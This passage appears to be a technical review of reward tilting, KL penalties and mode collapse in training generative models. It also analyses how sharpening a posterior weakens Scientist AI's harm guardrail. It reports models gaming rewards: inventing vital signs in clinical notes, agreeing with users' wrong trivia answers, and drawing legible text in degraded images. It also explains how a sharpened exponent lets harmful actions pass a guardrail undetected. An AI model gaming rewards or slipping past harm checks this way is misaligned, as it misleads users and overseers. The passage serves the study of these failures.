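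In the first experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations. An automated auditor scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as blood pressure readings nobody had mentioned. Another model then rewrote the auditor's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the base model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, training lowered the share to 1.0 percent and raised quality slightly, to 0.658. A stronger language model supplied the "true" labels, so the result doesn't show how physicians would rate the notes.

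The second experiment used trivia questions with known answers. A user stated a belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time, and sharpening at β = 4 with the judge's score raised this to 37.7 percent. After correction with 256 labels from the base model, the error rate was still above 33 percent. With 256 labels from the envelope, it was 2.1 percent. The correction replaced the judge's score with the truth for each labelled answer. A judge that generalizes from its corrections might need fewer labels, or it might generalize incorrectly.

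### GARDO: penalizing only doubtful outputs

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators without true labels. A typical proxy reward measures whether software can read the text that the prompt asked for. A model that maximizes this reward learns to draw legible words in noisy, blurred pictures. A KL penalty on every image prevents that but slows learning.

GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it counts how many others in the batch the image beats on the proxy reward, and compares this with the average count under two other reward models. It penalizes the images that rank unusually high on the proxy alone, which are about 10 percent of the total. The method also resets the reference model from time to time, and gives good images extra credit if they differ from the rest of their group.

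The table shows results after 600 training steps. The preference score comes from a separate model of human taste that was not used in training.

| Training method | Text accuracy | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

On a second task, which tested whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement, GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a penalty on every image. GARDO reduced the drop in preference score but did not eliminate it. The score was 9.70 for the base model, 6.91 after training without a penalty, and 9.27 with GARDO.

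The method trains on most images as a plain maximizer would, and restrains the model only where the reward models disagree. This protects against the proxy's mistakes only when the other reward models don't share them. If all three overrate the same images, the penalty never applies to those images. He et al. say the main limitation is that the method depends on extra reward models, and they leave open whether it would be feasible for video.

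### What an entropy bonus protects against

None of these methods relies on proportional sampling alone to guard against a wrong reward, and Jiralerspong and colleagues give a theoretical reason why that might be unwise. They prove that maximizing log-reward plus an entropy (randomness) bonus, as a GFlowNet in effect does, is equivalent to planning for the worst case within a particular set of rewards. For a choice made in a single step, the sampler does as well as possible against an adversary who adds a correction δ(x) to each log-reward, subject to

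Σ exp(−β · δ(x)) ≤ 1

Every term in the sum is positive, so with two or more outputs each term must be below 1. Every δ(x) must therefore be above zero, which means the adversary can only raise rewards. For example, with two outputs and β = 1, equal corrections must be at least 0.69 each. For objects built in several steps, the corrections add up, so the set moves further from the estimated rewards as objects get longer. The guarantee therefore covers rewards that are higher than estimated, rather than the overestimated rewards that designers worry about.

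This objection to proportional sampling is weaker than it seems. The entropy of a distribution over n outputs equals log n minus its KL divergence from uniform. In a single-step choice log n is constant, so an entropy bonus produces the same sampler as an equally weighted penalty for KL divergence from uniform. The KL version has a different guarantee, which requires only that the average of exp(−β · δ(x)) over the base be at most 1, so some rewards can be lower than estimated if others are higher. The theorem therefore shows that the entropy version is a poor way to establish robustness, but it doesn't show that the sampler lacks robustness.

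The two versions produce different samplers when objects can take different numbers of steps to build. The entropy bonus then favours longer objects, because each extra step adds room for randomness. The same problem keeps a GFlowNet from stopping at an excellent short peptide, and in this case the theorem is an argument against proportional sampling.

Even the KL version of the guarantee weakens as the exponent β rises. For a group of outputs with total base probability q, it can cover reward overestimates only up to a factor of (1/q)^(1/β). For the top twelve molecules, that factor is about 83,000 at β = 1, 1.42 at β = 32 and 1.09 at β = 128.

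## Sharpening a posterior over theories

When a sampler's outputs are theories about the world and people use it to judge how likely each theory is, only one exponent gives the correct probabilities. A chemist sampling molecules, by contrast, can defend any exponent that produces useful ones, since the choice mostly reflects how much variety the laboratory wants.

Let τ be a theory and D the observed data. The *prior*, P(τ), is the theory's probability before anyone sees the data. The *likelihood*, P(D|τ), is the probability of the data if the theory is true. By Bayes' rule, the theory's probability given the data, its *posterior*, is proportional to the product of the two. If the reward is

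R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D|τ)

and the base distribution is uniform, then sampling at β = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. As β goes to infinity, the sampler returns only the most probable theory.

Setting β = 2 squares the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting every observation twice. Ten independent observations that each favour one theory by 2 to 1 give odds of 1,024 to 1, which β = 2 raises to about a million to 1 without any new data. The exponent also squares the prior. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues use a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less likely, or about a million times less likely at β = 2.

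An exponent of 1 also makes the result independent of how the theories are listed. Suppose one theory has 90 percent of the posterior and its rival has 10 percent. If someone lists the rival as ten differently worded versions with 1 percent each, they total 10 percent at β = 1. At β = 2, the rival gets 1.2 percent as a single entry but only 0.12 percent in total as ten. This matters for a system whose theories are computer programs, because many programs can encode the same causal model, as Bengio and colleagues note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

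### Averaging over theories

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. To estimate whether an action would cause harm, an ideal version would average the predictions of all the theories:

P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, τ) · P(τ | D)

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues base a safety argument on this average. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and only one predicts that an action is harmful. The average probability of harm is 50 percent, and a *guardrail*, a check that blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high, would reject the action. Ordinary training often leads a network to assign all probability to one theory, because the usual objectives score that just as well as dividing it between both. The estimate is then close to zero or one, depending on which theory the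 network learned. Averaging also lets the guardrail reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible readings of an ambiguous safety rule.

More data may not settle which theory is right. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio points out that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of purely observational data. For example, records might show that people who take a supplement are healthier, either because the supplement improves health or because healthy people are more inclined to take it. The records may fit both explanations equally well, but only the first predicts that giving someone the supplement will help.

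Two exactly equal theories would keep 50 percent each at any exponent, but a small difference between them is enough to change this. If the theory that predicts no harm is one bit shorter and both fit the data equally well, the estimated probability of harm is 33 percent at β = 1 but 0.1 percent at β = 10. The argument for averaging therefore requires an exponent near 1 as well as training that finds both theories.

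### How fast the harm estimate falls

Suppose the first theory has a posterior of 90 percent and predicts no harm, while the second has 10 percent and predicts certain harm. The estimated harm is then

1 / (1 + 9^β)

and a guardrail that rejects anything at or above 1 percent acts as follows.

| β | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | rejects |
| 2 | 1.2% | rejects |
| 3 | 0.14% | allows |
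| 4 | 0.015% | allows |

The guardrail stops blocking such decisions at a β of about 2.1. At β = 3, it would allow all of them, although about 10% would end in harm if the original posterior is right. At β = 32, an exponent used for molecules, the estimated probability of harm would be below one in 10^30.

In this example, the designers could compensate by lowering the threshold. Doubling the exponent doubles the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so a threshold of 0.01 percent at β = 2 is equivalent to one of 1 percent at β = 1. But no such adjustment works in general, because sharpening can change which of two actions looks more dangerous. Suppose a second action has a 5 percent chance of causing harm if the first theory is true and none if the second is. At β = 1 its estimated harm is 4.5 percent, less than half that of the original action. At β = 2 it is 4.9 percent, about four times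 the original action's 1.2 percent. Any threshold that blocks the original action at β = 2 also blocks the second, even though the second is safer.

### One correct answer at every exponent

Another argument for Scientist AI is that its training has a single correct result. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that if several answers to a question satisfied the training objective equally well, a hidden agent inside the system could choose among them to influence events. They therefore want each question to have exactly one valid probability. They note an exception for questions that assume something impossible, where any answer satisfies the objective.

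Uniqueness alone doesn't favour β = 1, because the tilted distribution is unique at every finite exponent. A system trained towards β = 3 would also have one correct answer to each question (0.14 percent in the example), leaving no room for a hidden agent to choose. People still have to choose the exponent before training, since the argument limits only the choices available to the trained system.

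In the 2025 paper's plan, Bengio and colleagues mention temperature only when discussing run-time search. They say that changing a GFlowNet's temperature can turn it into an approximate optimizer, which could help the system find short explanations that make its predictions more certain. This sharpens the search for explanations without sharpening the probabilities assigned to them.

### What LawZero's 2026 papers fix

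LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, set out a more formal design in *Safety from Honesty* (Bengio et al., 2026). *Safety from Honesty* defines the target for the system's *Predictor* as the prior conditioned on a fixed dataset, and requires a training objective that is zero at this posterior and positive everywhere else. The posterior has no temperature or exponent, so the requirement fixes β at 1. A Predictor that matched a sharpened posterior would not minimize the objective.

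The organization's less technical accounts don't introduce a temperature either. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes a neutral estimator of probabilities and a separate generator that proposes hypotheses, and argues that the generator doesn't have to be neutral because the estimator checks what it produces. A developer could apparently sharpen the generator without changing the estimator's probabilities. But the system can also answer a question by averaging over the generator's proposals. If a sharpened generator rarely proposed the alarming theory, that average could leave it out even though the estimator would have given it a probability of 10 percent.

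The designers have to choose the guardrail's threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause a harm the designers have listed. The system withholds the answer. The formal version of the guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit.

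This comparison is also sensitive to the exponent. Suppose both theories in the 90/10 example put the chance of harm at 1 percent if the system stays silent. If it answers, the first theory still predicts 1 percent, while the second predicts certain harm. Answering then raises the log-odds of harm by 2.5 at β = 1, by 0.80 at β = 2 and by 0.13 at β = 3. The increase drops below 0.5 between β = 2 and β = 3, so a limit of 0.5 would again fail to catch it beyond that point.

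*Safety from Honesty* calls a Predictor *epistemically cautious* if, as training continues, it almost never expresses confidence that the true posterior doesn't support. A sharpened Predictor would not meet this definition. At a tolerance of 5 percent, a Predictor fails if it gives an event less than 2.5 percent when the event's posterior probability is above 5 percent. The example at β = 2 fails because it gives 1.2 percent instead of 10. More computing power wouldn't help, because it would only bring the Predictor closer to the sharpened target.

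The paper's main theorem concerns Predictors that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. It bounds the chance that training produces one by the product of two numbers:

- the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss;
- the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. Serious harm would require many mistaken safety judgments that all support the same outcome, and training doesn't reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. In one illustration, a chatbot must get 10,000 harmful replies past the guardrail. If the guardrail had an independent 1 percent chance of missing each reply, the probability of missing them all would be 10^−20,000. They present this as a rough guide to scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

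A raised exponent would cause coordinated mistakes without any such coincidence, because it lowers the estimate for every harm that only the less probable theories predict, across all users and questions. The theorem addresses dangerous Predictors that arise by accident while training aims at the true posterior, so it doesn't cover a developer who sets a different target.

Tests of a system's answers might not reveal that its posterior has been sharpened. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checked whether seven language models obey the law of total probability, which requires a direct answer to equal the weighted average of the answers given each possible hidden cause. The average gap between the two ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. This test can detect a system that sharpens each answer separately. If two causes are equally likely and an event has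 a 90 percent chance under one and 30 percent under the other, sharpening every answer at β = 2 produces a gap of 0.52 in log-odds. But a system that sharpens its posterior over theories and then averages correctly has no gap, because its probabilities are still consistent with each other. Detecting that kind of sharpening requires comparing the system's estimates with how often the events happen.

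### Using the most alarming plausible theory

A guardrail could instead use the highest harm estimate from any plausible theory. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can fail if that member is in the minority, but the true risk can't exceed the committee's highest estimate.

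Theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If the true theory has nonzero prior probability and α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is plausible at every point as data arrive, so the highest harm estimate among plausible theories is never below the true risk.

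In the 90/10 example with α = 5 percent, the second theory qualifies and the guardrail acts on an estimate of 100 percent. Sharpening the posterior pushes the second theory's share below 5 percent once β exceeds about 1.3. The theory then stops qualifying, and the estimate drops from 100 percent to zero. Taking the maximum therefore still requires a correct posterior, though with a smaller α the theory would qualify up to a higher β.

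In a simulated game used to test both kinds of guardrail, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a set limit. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail that averaged over the posterior prevented all explosions when its rejection threshold was low, but allowed many at higher thresholds. The guardrail based on the most alarming theory allowed few explosions when α was close to zero, but it rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. At intermediate values of α, the two performed similarly.

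The most alarming plausible theory is hard to find, and the 2024 paper suggests searching for it by sampling at a low temperature. This means sharpening the posterior multiplied by the predicted harm. If the 90 percent theory predicted a 1 percent risk instead of none, the product would be 0.009 for that theory and 0.1 for the alarming one. A sampler would draw the alarming theory 92 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.99 percent at β = 4. Sharpening this product makes the guardrail more cautious, whereas sharpening the posterior alone makes it less cautious.

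### Cold posteriors

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as mutually reinforcing, with no trade-off between them, while describing the safety case as an argument that rests on assumptions. If β = 1 also gives the best predictions, developers have no reason to raise it. Experience with *Bayesian neural networks* complicates that premise. These systems keep a probability distribution over a network's weights and average the predictions of many possible networks.

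Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that such networks often predict better with a *cold posterior*, one with an exponent β above 1. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), they argued that at β = 1, averaging over many networks did worse than even a single network trained in the ordinary way. This was surprising because the true posterior should predict best when the prior and likelihood are right.

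One of several later explanations is that the usual priors are poor. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) shows that common priors over weights can imply a surprising amount of randomness in classification labels. A cold posterior usually reduces this randomness.

Another explanation, from *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), is that curated labels can carry more evidence than the likelihood assumes. If a picture enters a dataset only when three people independently agree on its label, that label represents three observations, so cubing its likelihood is correct. The theory predicts that the benefit of cold posteriors should disappear if the labels become noisy. In experiments, adding label noise did remove the benefit, and with enough noise, temperatures close to 1 worked better.

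*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* attributes most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. It found that cold posteriors were unnecessary for near-optimal performance and could hurt it. But according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), accounting for augmentation doesn't remove the effect in every model, and no explanation was complete.

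More recent work partly explains the cold posterior effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the posterior underfits, that is, fits the data too loosely. *Priors Matter* (2025) finds a clear link between lower temperatures and better performance in agents that learn simple video games, but notes that a cold posterior understates uncertainty by design.

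This evidence applies only partly to Scientist AI. Its designers propose a single network that generates theories, not a distribution over the weights of many networks. Their formal argument also requires at least one available theory to be correct, which removes one reason a cold posterior might help. But a real system may not meet that condition, and its developers might then find that a higher exponent improves test results.

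If the posterior correctly gives an event a 10 percent chance, a system that must answer yes or no will answer no at every exponent β and be right 90 percent of the time, so an accuracy test can't detect the sharpening. The average logarithmic penalty, which is especially large for confident mistakes, does detect it, rising from 0.33 at β = 1 to 0.45 at β = 2 and 0.88 at β = 4. Even this penalty would miss the problem if the test questions included none of the rare harms that a guardrail is meant to catch.

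### Sharpening the evidence or the whole posterior

An exponent can apply to the whole posterior or to the likelihood alone:

- whole posterior: P(τ)^β · P(D|τ)^β
- likelihood only: P(τ) · P(D|τ)^β

As β goes to infinity, the second version selects the theories that fit the data best and uses the prior only to divide probability among those that tie. The difference can be large even at β = 2. In each row below, the theory that predicts no harm has 90 percent of the unsharpened posterior, and its rival predicts certain harm.

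| Prior odds for the harmless theory | Odds from the data | Harm estimate, whole posterior at β = 2 | Harm estimate, likelihood only at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 27 to 1 | 1.2% | 0.41% |

In the first row, both theories fit the data equally well, as with the two explanations of the supplement, so sharpening the likelihood leaves the estimate at 10 percent. Sharpening the whole posterior turns a mild preference for the simpler theory into near certainty. In the last row, the data outweigh a prior that favoured the alarming theory, and sharpening only the likelihood lowers the estimate further.

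The two versions also suit different problems. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) shows that an exponent on the likelihood is enough to correct for augmented data, because the mistake is in how much evidence each image counts for.

A developer can get a similar effect without an exponent. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* shows that cold posteriors are ordinary Bayesian posteriors for a different prior and likelihood. In Scientist AI, a prior that quartered with each extra bit instead of halving would be equivalent to squaring the original, and it would reduce the harm estimate in the first row to 1.2 percent. *Safety from Honesty* formally requires every causal model to have some prior probability, and a steeper prior would still satisfy that requirement. The prior is meant to be broad and neutral, however, and the paper's analysis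 doesn't cover deliberately engineered priors. Fixing β at 1 therefore protects minority theories only if the prior is also reasonable.

### When the exponent should be below 1

The statistician Peter Grünwald gives the opposite advice for cases where every available theory is wrong. His method, SafeBayes, puts an exponent of at most 1 on the likelihood, so that the data change the theories' probabilities more slowly. For each candidate exponent, it goes through the data in order and measures how badly a theory drawn at random from the resulting posterior predicts the next observation. It then chooses the exponent with the smallest total error.

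Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated the problem in 2017 with a regression task. Only some of the data points were noisy, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Standard Bayesian inference favoured needlessly complicated curves even though a simple, correct one was available. Lowering the exponent largely fixed this.

Repeated evidence is a simpler reason to use a low exponent. Suppose ten news articles copy one report that favours a theory by 2 to 1. A likelihood that treats the articles as independent gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, and raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 would restore them. This is the reverse of the curated labels, where one record represented several observations.

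Scientist AI would learn largely from text, where copying is common. Its designers propose recording in the dataset who made each claim, where and when, so that a theory could explain ten articles as coming from one report. If the system learned those connections correctly, the unsharpened posterior (β = 1) would count the report once. If it missed them, even that posterior would be overconfident, and raising β would make the error worse.

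## How the temperature falls during training

A developer can choose a mild exponent and still end up with a sharp sampler, because training often applies the same reward many times, and each application multiplies the odds again.

### How rounds of training add up

In the formulas so far, the KL penalty measured distance from a fixed base model. Many training methods instead use a *moving reference*, which they replace after each round with the newly trained model. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out the consequence for image generators and call it *accumulated tilting*.

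Suppose the reward r stays fixed and every round reaches its exact optimum. If p_k is the model after k rounds, then

p_{k+1}(x) = p_k(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z_k

Each round contributes another factor of exp(r/λ), so after K rounds

p_K(x) = p₀(x) · exp(K · r(x)/λ) / Z

With r = log R, the exponent after K rounds is β = K/λ. A penalty of λ = 1 gives plain proportional sampling after one round, but β = 50 after 50 rounds. In the three-option example with a uniform base, A's share of the draws rises from 41.7 percent after the first round to 99.5 percent after the fiftieth, leaving B with 0.5 percent and C with almost nothing.

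A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would see almost no change. In the molecule example, 128 rounds at λ = 1 raise the twelve best molecules' share of the draws from almost zero to 90 percent. The KL divergence between consecutive models is never more than about 0.0014 nats, and the 128 divergences sum to about 0.05 nats. Yet the final model is 9.8 nats from the base, because KL divergences along a path don't add up to the divergence between its ends.

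Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because rounds usually end before reaching the optimum and many methods move the reference only part of the way towards the new model. Zhu and colleagues expect partial updates to slow the accumulation without stopping it.

Many methods divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, which can also make the temperature fall faster. As the model improves, its scores bunch together, and the division magnifies the differences that remain. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are right and about 0.1 when 99 percent are. At the same λ, a round therefore adds about five times as much to the exponent in the second case.

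Exponents also add when separate stages of a system use the same reward. If one stage tilts by R^β₁ and the next by R^β₂, the result is tilted by R^(β₁+β₂). Suppose one team trains a molecule sampler at β = 32, a second team fine-tunes it at β = 32 with the same reward, and a final program picks from a very large batch with weights of R^32. The overall exponent is 96. If one of the twelve best molecules is harmful, its share of the draws rises from 0.0029 percent after the first stage to 1.9 percent after the last, although no stage used an exponent above 32. Stages with different rewards have a similar effect on any output that all of those rewards overrate.

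### Resetting the reference

Language-model developers sometimes move the reference on purpose. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs with a penalty of λ = 0.0001. They found that the penalty could come to dominate the objective, so that the model hardly changed. When progress stalled or test scores fell, they copied the current model into the reference and restarted the optimizer.

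A longer first run without a reset ended with a sudden drop in scores on programming problems. With resets, the model kept improving, and its average scores rose by 13.9 percentage points on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

The formula K/λ is a poor guide to this model's final exponent because training stopped far short of the exact optimum. At λ = 0.0001, even a single run has a nominal exponent of 10,000, and its exact optimum would contain practically no wrong answers. The resets mattered because the measured divergence started again from zero after each one, so the penalty did not count the distance the model had already moved. Over a series of resets, the penalty therefore does not limit the total distance from the original model.

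### From a penalty of 0.04 to none

The NVIDIA penalty was already small compared with earlier ones. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind many reasoning models. For each question, GRPO draws a group of answers and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek originally used a KL penalty with λ = 0.04.

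In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, an open recipe for training reasoning models, which dropped the penalty altogether. They argued that the penalty makes sense when the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began. Learning to write long chains of reasoning requires a large move, so they considered the restriction unnecessary. They also replaced the learned reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, which is harder to exploit.

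Their model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from almost zero to 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for a plain GRPO baseline. The paper attributes the 20-point gain to five other changes, such as skipping questions that the model always or never answers correctly. It gives no separate result for removing the penalty, so it doesn't show that the removal helped.

GRPO *clips* its updates, so an answer stops earning credit once its probability has moved too far from its value at the start of the round. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unlikely tokens gain probability slowly. *DAPO*, among its other changes, raised the upper limit to 28 percent, which kept the answers more varied.

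Clipping also has a moving reference, because the starting probabilities change every round. If a token's probability rose by the full 28 percent each time, it could go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 rounds. Clipping therefore limits how fast the probabilities change, while a penalty tied to the original model also limits how far they move from their original values.

Liu and colleagues cite three more projects from 2025 that argued for removing the penalty, but they kept a small one themselves. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for image generation and 0.02 for image editing, where the researchers considered collapse more likely. The table converts these settings to exponents. Its last column gives the odds of an output over an otherwise equally likely one that scores 0.1 lower, if the raw score serves as r.

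| Recipe | λ | 1/λ | Odds for a score gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.04 | 25 | 12 |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, editing | 0.02 | 50 | 148 |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, generation | 0.01 | 100 | 22,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10^434 |
| *DAPO* | 0 | no limit | no limit |

These odds describe the exact optimum, which training rarely reaches, and they would change if the scores were divided by their standard deviation. Even so, the drop from 0.04 to 0.0001 turned a moderate preference into a target that effectively allows only the best score.

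### A target that has already collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective often causes a model to lose variety, though developers tend to blame poor exploration or unstable training. At λ = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a score gap of 0.1 between two replies that were equally likely before training gives odds of more than 10^43 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. A perfect optimizer would in practice produce only that reply.

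A mathematical appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output with nonzero probability under the reference keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. This result and the opposite one above are both correct because they define collapse differently. A reply that appears once in 10^43 draws has a nonzero probability but is too rare to appear in practice.

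Lowering λ doesn't improve a rare correct answer's odds against a common one with the same score either, since outputs with equal scores keep their reference odds at every λ. A lower penalty can favour the rarer answer only if its score is higher. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output scored 0.75 and one about 6.7 times rarer scored 1.0. The formula makes the two equally likely at λ = 0.132, and the trained model's preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

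All these odds assume that the penalty averages over outputs from the model in training. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have penalized the divergence in the other direction, which averages over outputs from the reference. The optimum is then

λ · p₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest score that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This changes the result enormously. If two equally likely replies score 1.0 and 0.9, then at λ = 0.001 the weaker one keeps about 0.5 percent of the draws instead of one in 10^43. The exponents in the table are therefore nominal for any recipe that uses this kind of penalty.

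### Why training overshoots

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Because the rewards were equal, training should have preserved the base model's odds between the two answers. Unless those odds were extremely lopsided, the runs ended up more concentrated on one answer than their target distribution was.

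A theorem in Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, helps explain why. They study a simple learner that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. The odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where a is the *advantage*, the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger p and so gains faster.

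Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another 20 percent, and a wrong answer 50 percent at the start of training. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, the first correct answer has gone from 1.5 times as likely as the second to nearly five times as likely, even though both always earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential and inevitable. When correct answers tie, it is slower than exponential, because their advantages shrink as the wrong answers disappear. The theorem also covers only the average reward. With a KL penalty, training again ends at the tilted distribution, though a λ of 0.0001 pulls the model towards it very weakly.

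Some models can't represent the ideal distribution, as in Dymetman's test with three-token sequences. At high exponents, training ended at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the ideal distribution, where 1 would mean no overlap, although the same kind of model could have come within about 0.37.

Dymetman also fitted the model with an objective that penalizes it for missing correct sequences, so that it covered more of the ideal target. Its outputs were far more varied, but only 39 percent were correct, compared with 35 percent for the base model. The model was too limited to be both accurate and varied.

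A larger model that could represent the ideal target exactly still collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the base model at a high exponent β. The strong push towards correct answers early in training made the model settle on a few of them before it could spread probability across the others. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate exponent greatly reduced the collapse. Raising β gradually can therefore preserve more variety than starting with a high value, even when the final target is the same.

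### Training with and without a penalty

Several experiments suggest that even a tiny penalty is useful. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught a small vision-language model to answer questions about distances, sizes and positions in videos. Training easily collapsed without a penalty, and λ = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. They suggest that the cause of the collapse may be specific to this kind of task.

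When Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning model without a penalty, the randomness of its answers fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A penalty of 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did the looser clipping from *DAPO*, and the final recipe used both. Raising the token temperature during training only delayed the loss of variety. They think the argument for removing the penalty applies mainly to raw base models, which have to change a great deal. Their own model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and large changes might have damaged that ability.

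According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, weakening the penalty can increase the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. But it often makes training unstable, which can lead to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

Image generation experiments clearly show how much a model can lose outside its training task. Zhu and colleagues compare two versions of Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image models, one with a penalty and one without. Both versions were trained to put the right objects in the right arrangement, and both raised the task score from 0.63 to 0.95. But on unrelated prompts, scores from a separate model of human preferences were 0.87 for the original generator, 1.03 for the version with the penalty and 0.44 for the version without it.

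The penalty mattered much less when the training reward was a broad measure of human preference. The model scored 1.28 with the penalty and 1.24 without it, and the version without it did better on a separate aesthetic score. Omitting the penalty therefore does more damage when the reward leaves out more of what people want.

### Anchoring to the original model

Developers can keep a moving reference and still limit the total exponent by adding a second penalty, λ₀, for distance from the original model. Each round then maximizes

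average r − λ · KL(π ‖ p_k) − λ₀ · KL(π ‖ p₀)

If the model entering a round has exponent β_k, the exact optimum has exponent

β_{k+1} = (λ · β_k + 1) / (λ + λ₀)

Without the second penalty, the exponent rises by 1/λ every round. With the second penalty, it approaches but never exceeds 1/λ₀. If λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, the exponent reaches 6.1 after ten rounds and 9.9 after 50. With a moving reference alone, it reaches 50 after 50 rounds.

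Zhu and colleagues use this combination, with the same two coefficients, for a text-rendering task in their method, Centered Reward Distillation. The method approximates both divergences, so its true exponent may differ. It also strengthens the anchor for images that already score well, where there is less to gain and more risk of exploiting the reward.

The next table compares the results on text rendering. DiffusionNFT is an earlier method with a moving reference. Zhu and colleagues show that each of its rounds adds 2/λ to the exponent instead of 1/λ.

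| Training method | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO without a penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with a penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT produced the most legible text but by far the least appealing images, even though Zhu and colleagues report an early checkpoint, taken before its quality declined further. Their own method was five points less accurate but kept the original preference score. When they let its moving reference follow the model too quickly, the images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger anchor generally gave better-looking images but slowed learning.

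### Rescaling rewards to keep good answers equal

An anchor limits the exponent but does nothing for correct answers that the base model rarely gives. GX-Chen and colleagues address this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good score. In each batch, the method finds z, the good output that is most probable under the reference model, and gives every other good output y the score

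r(z) + λ · (log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

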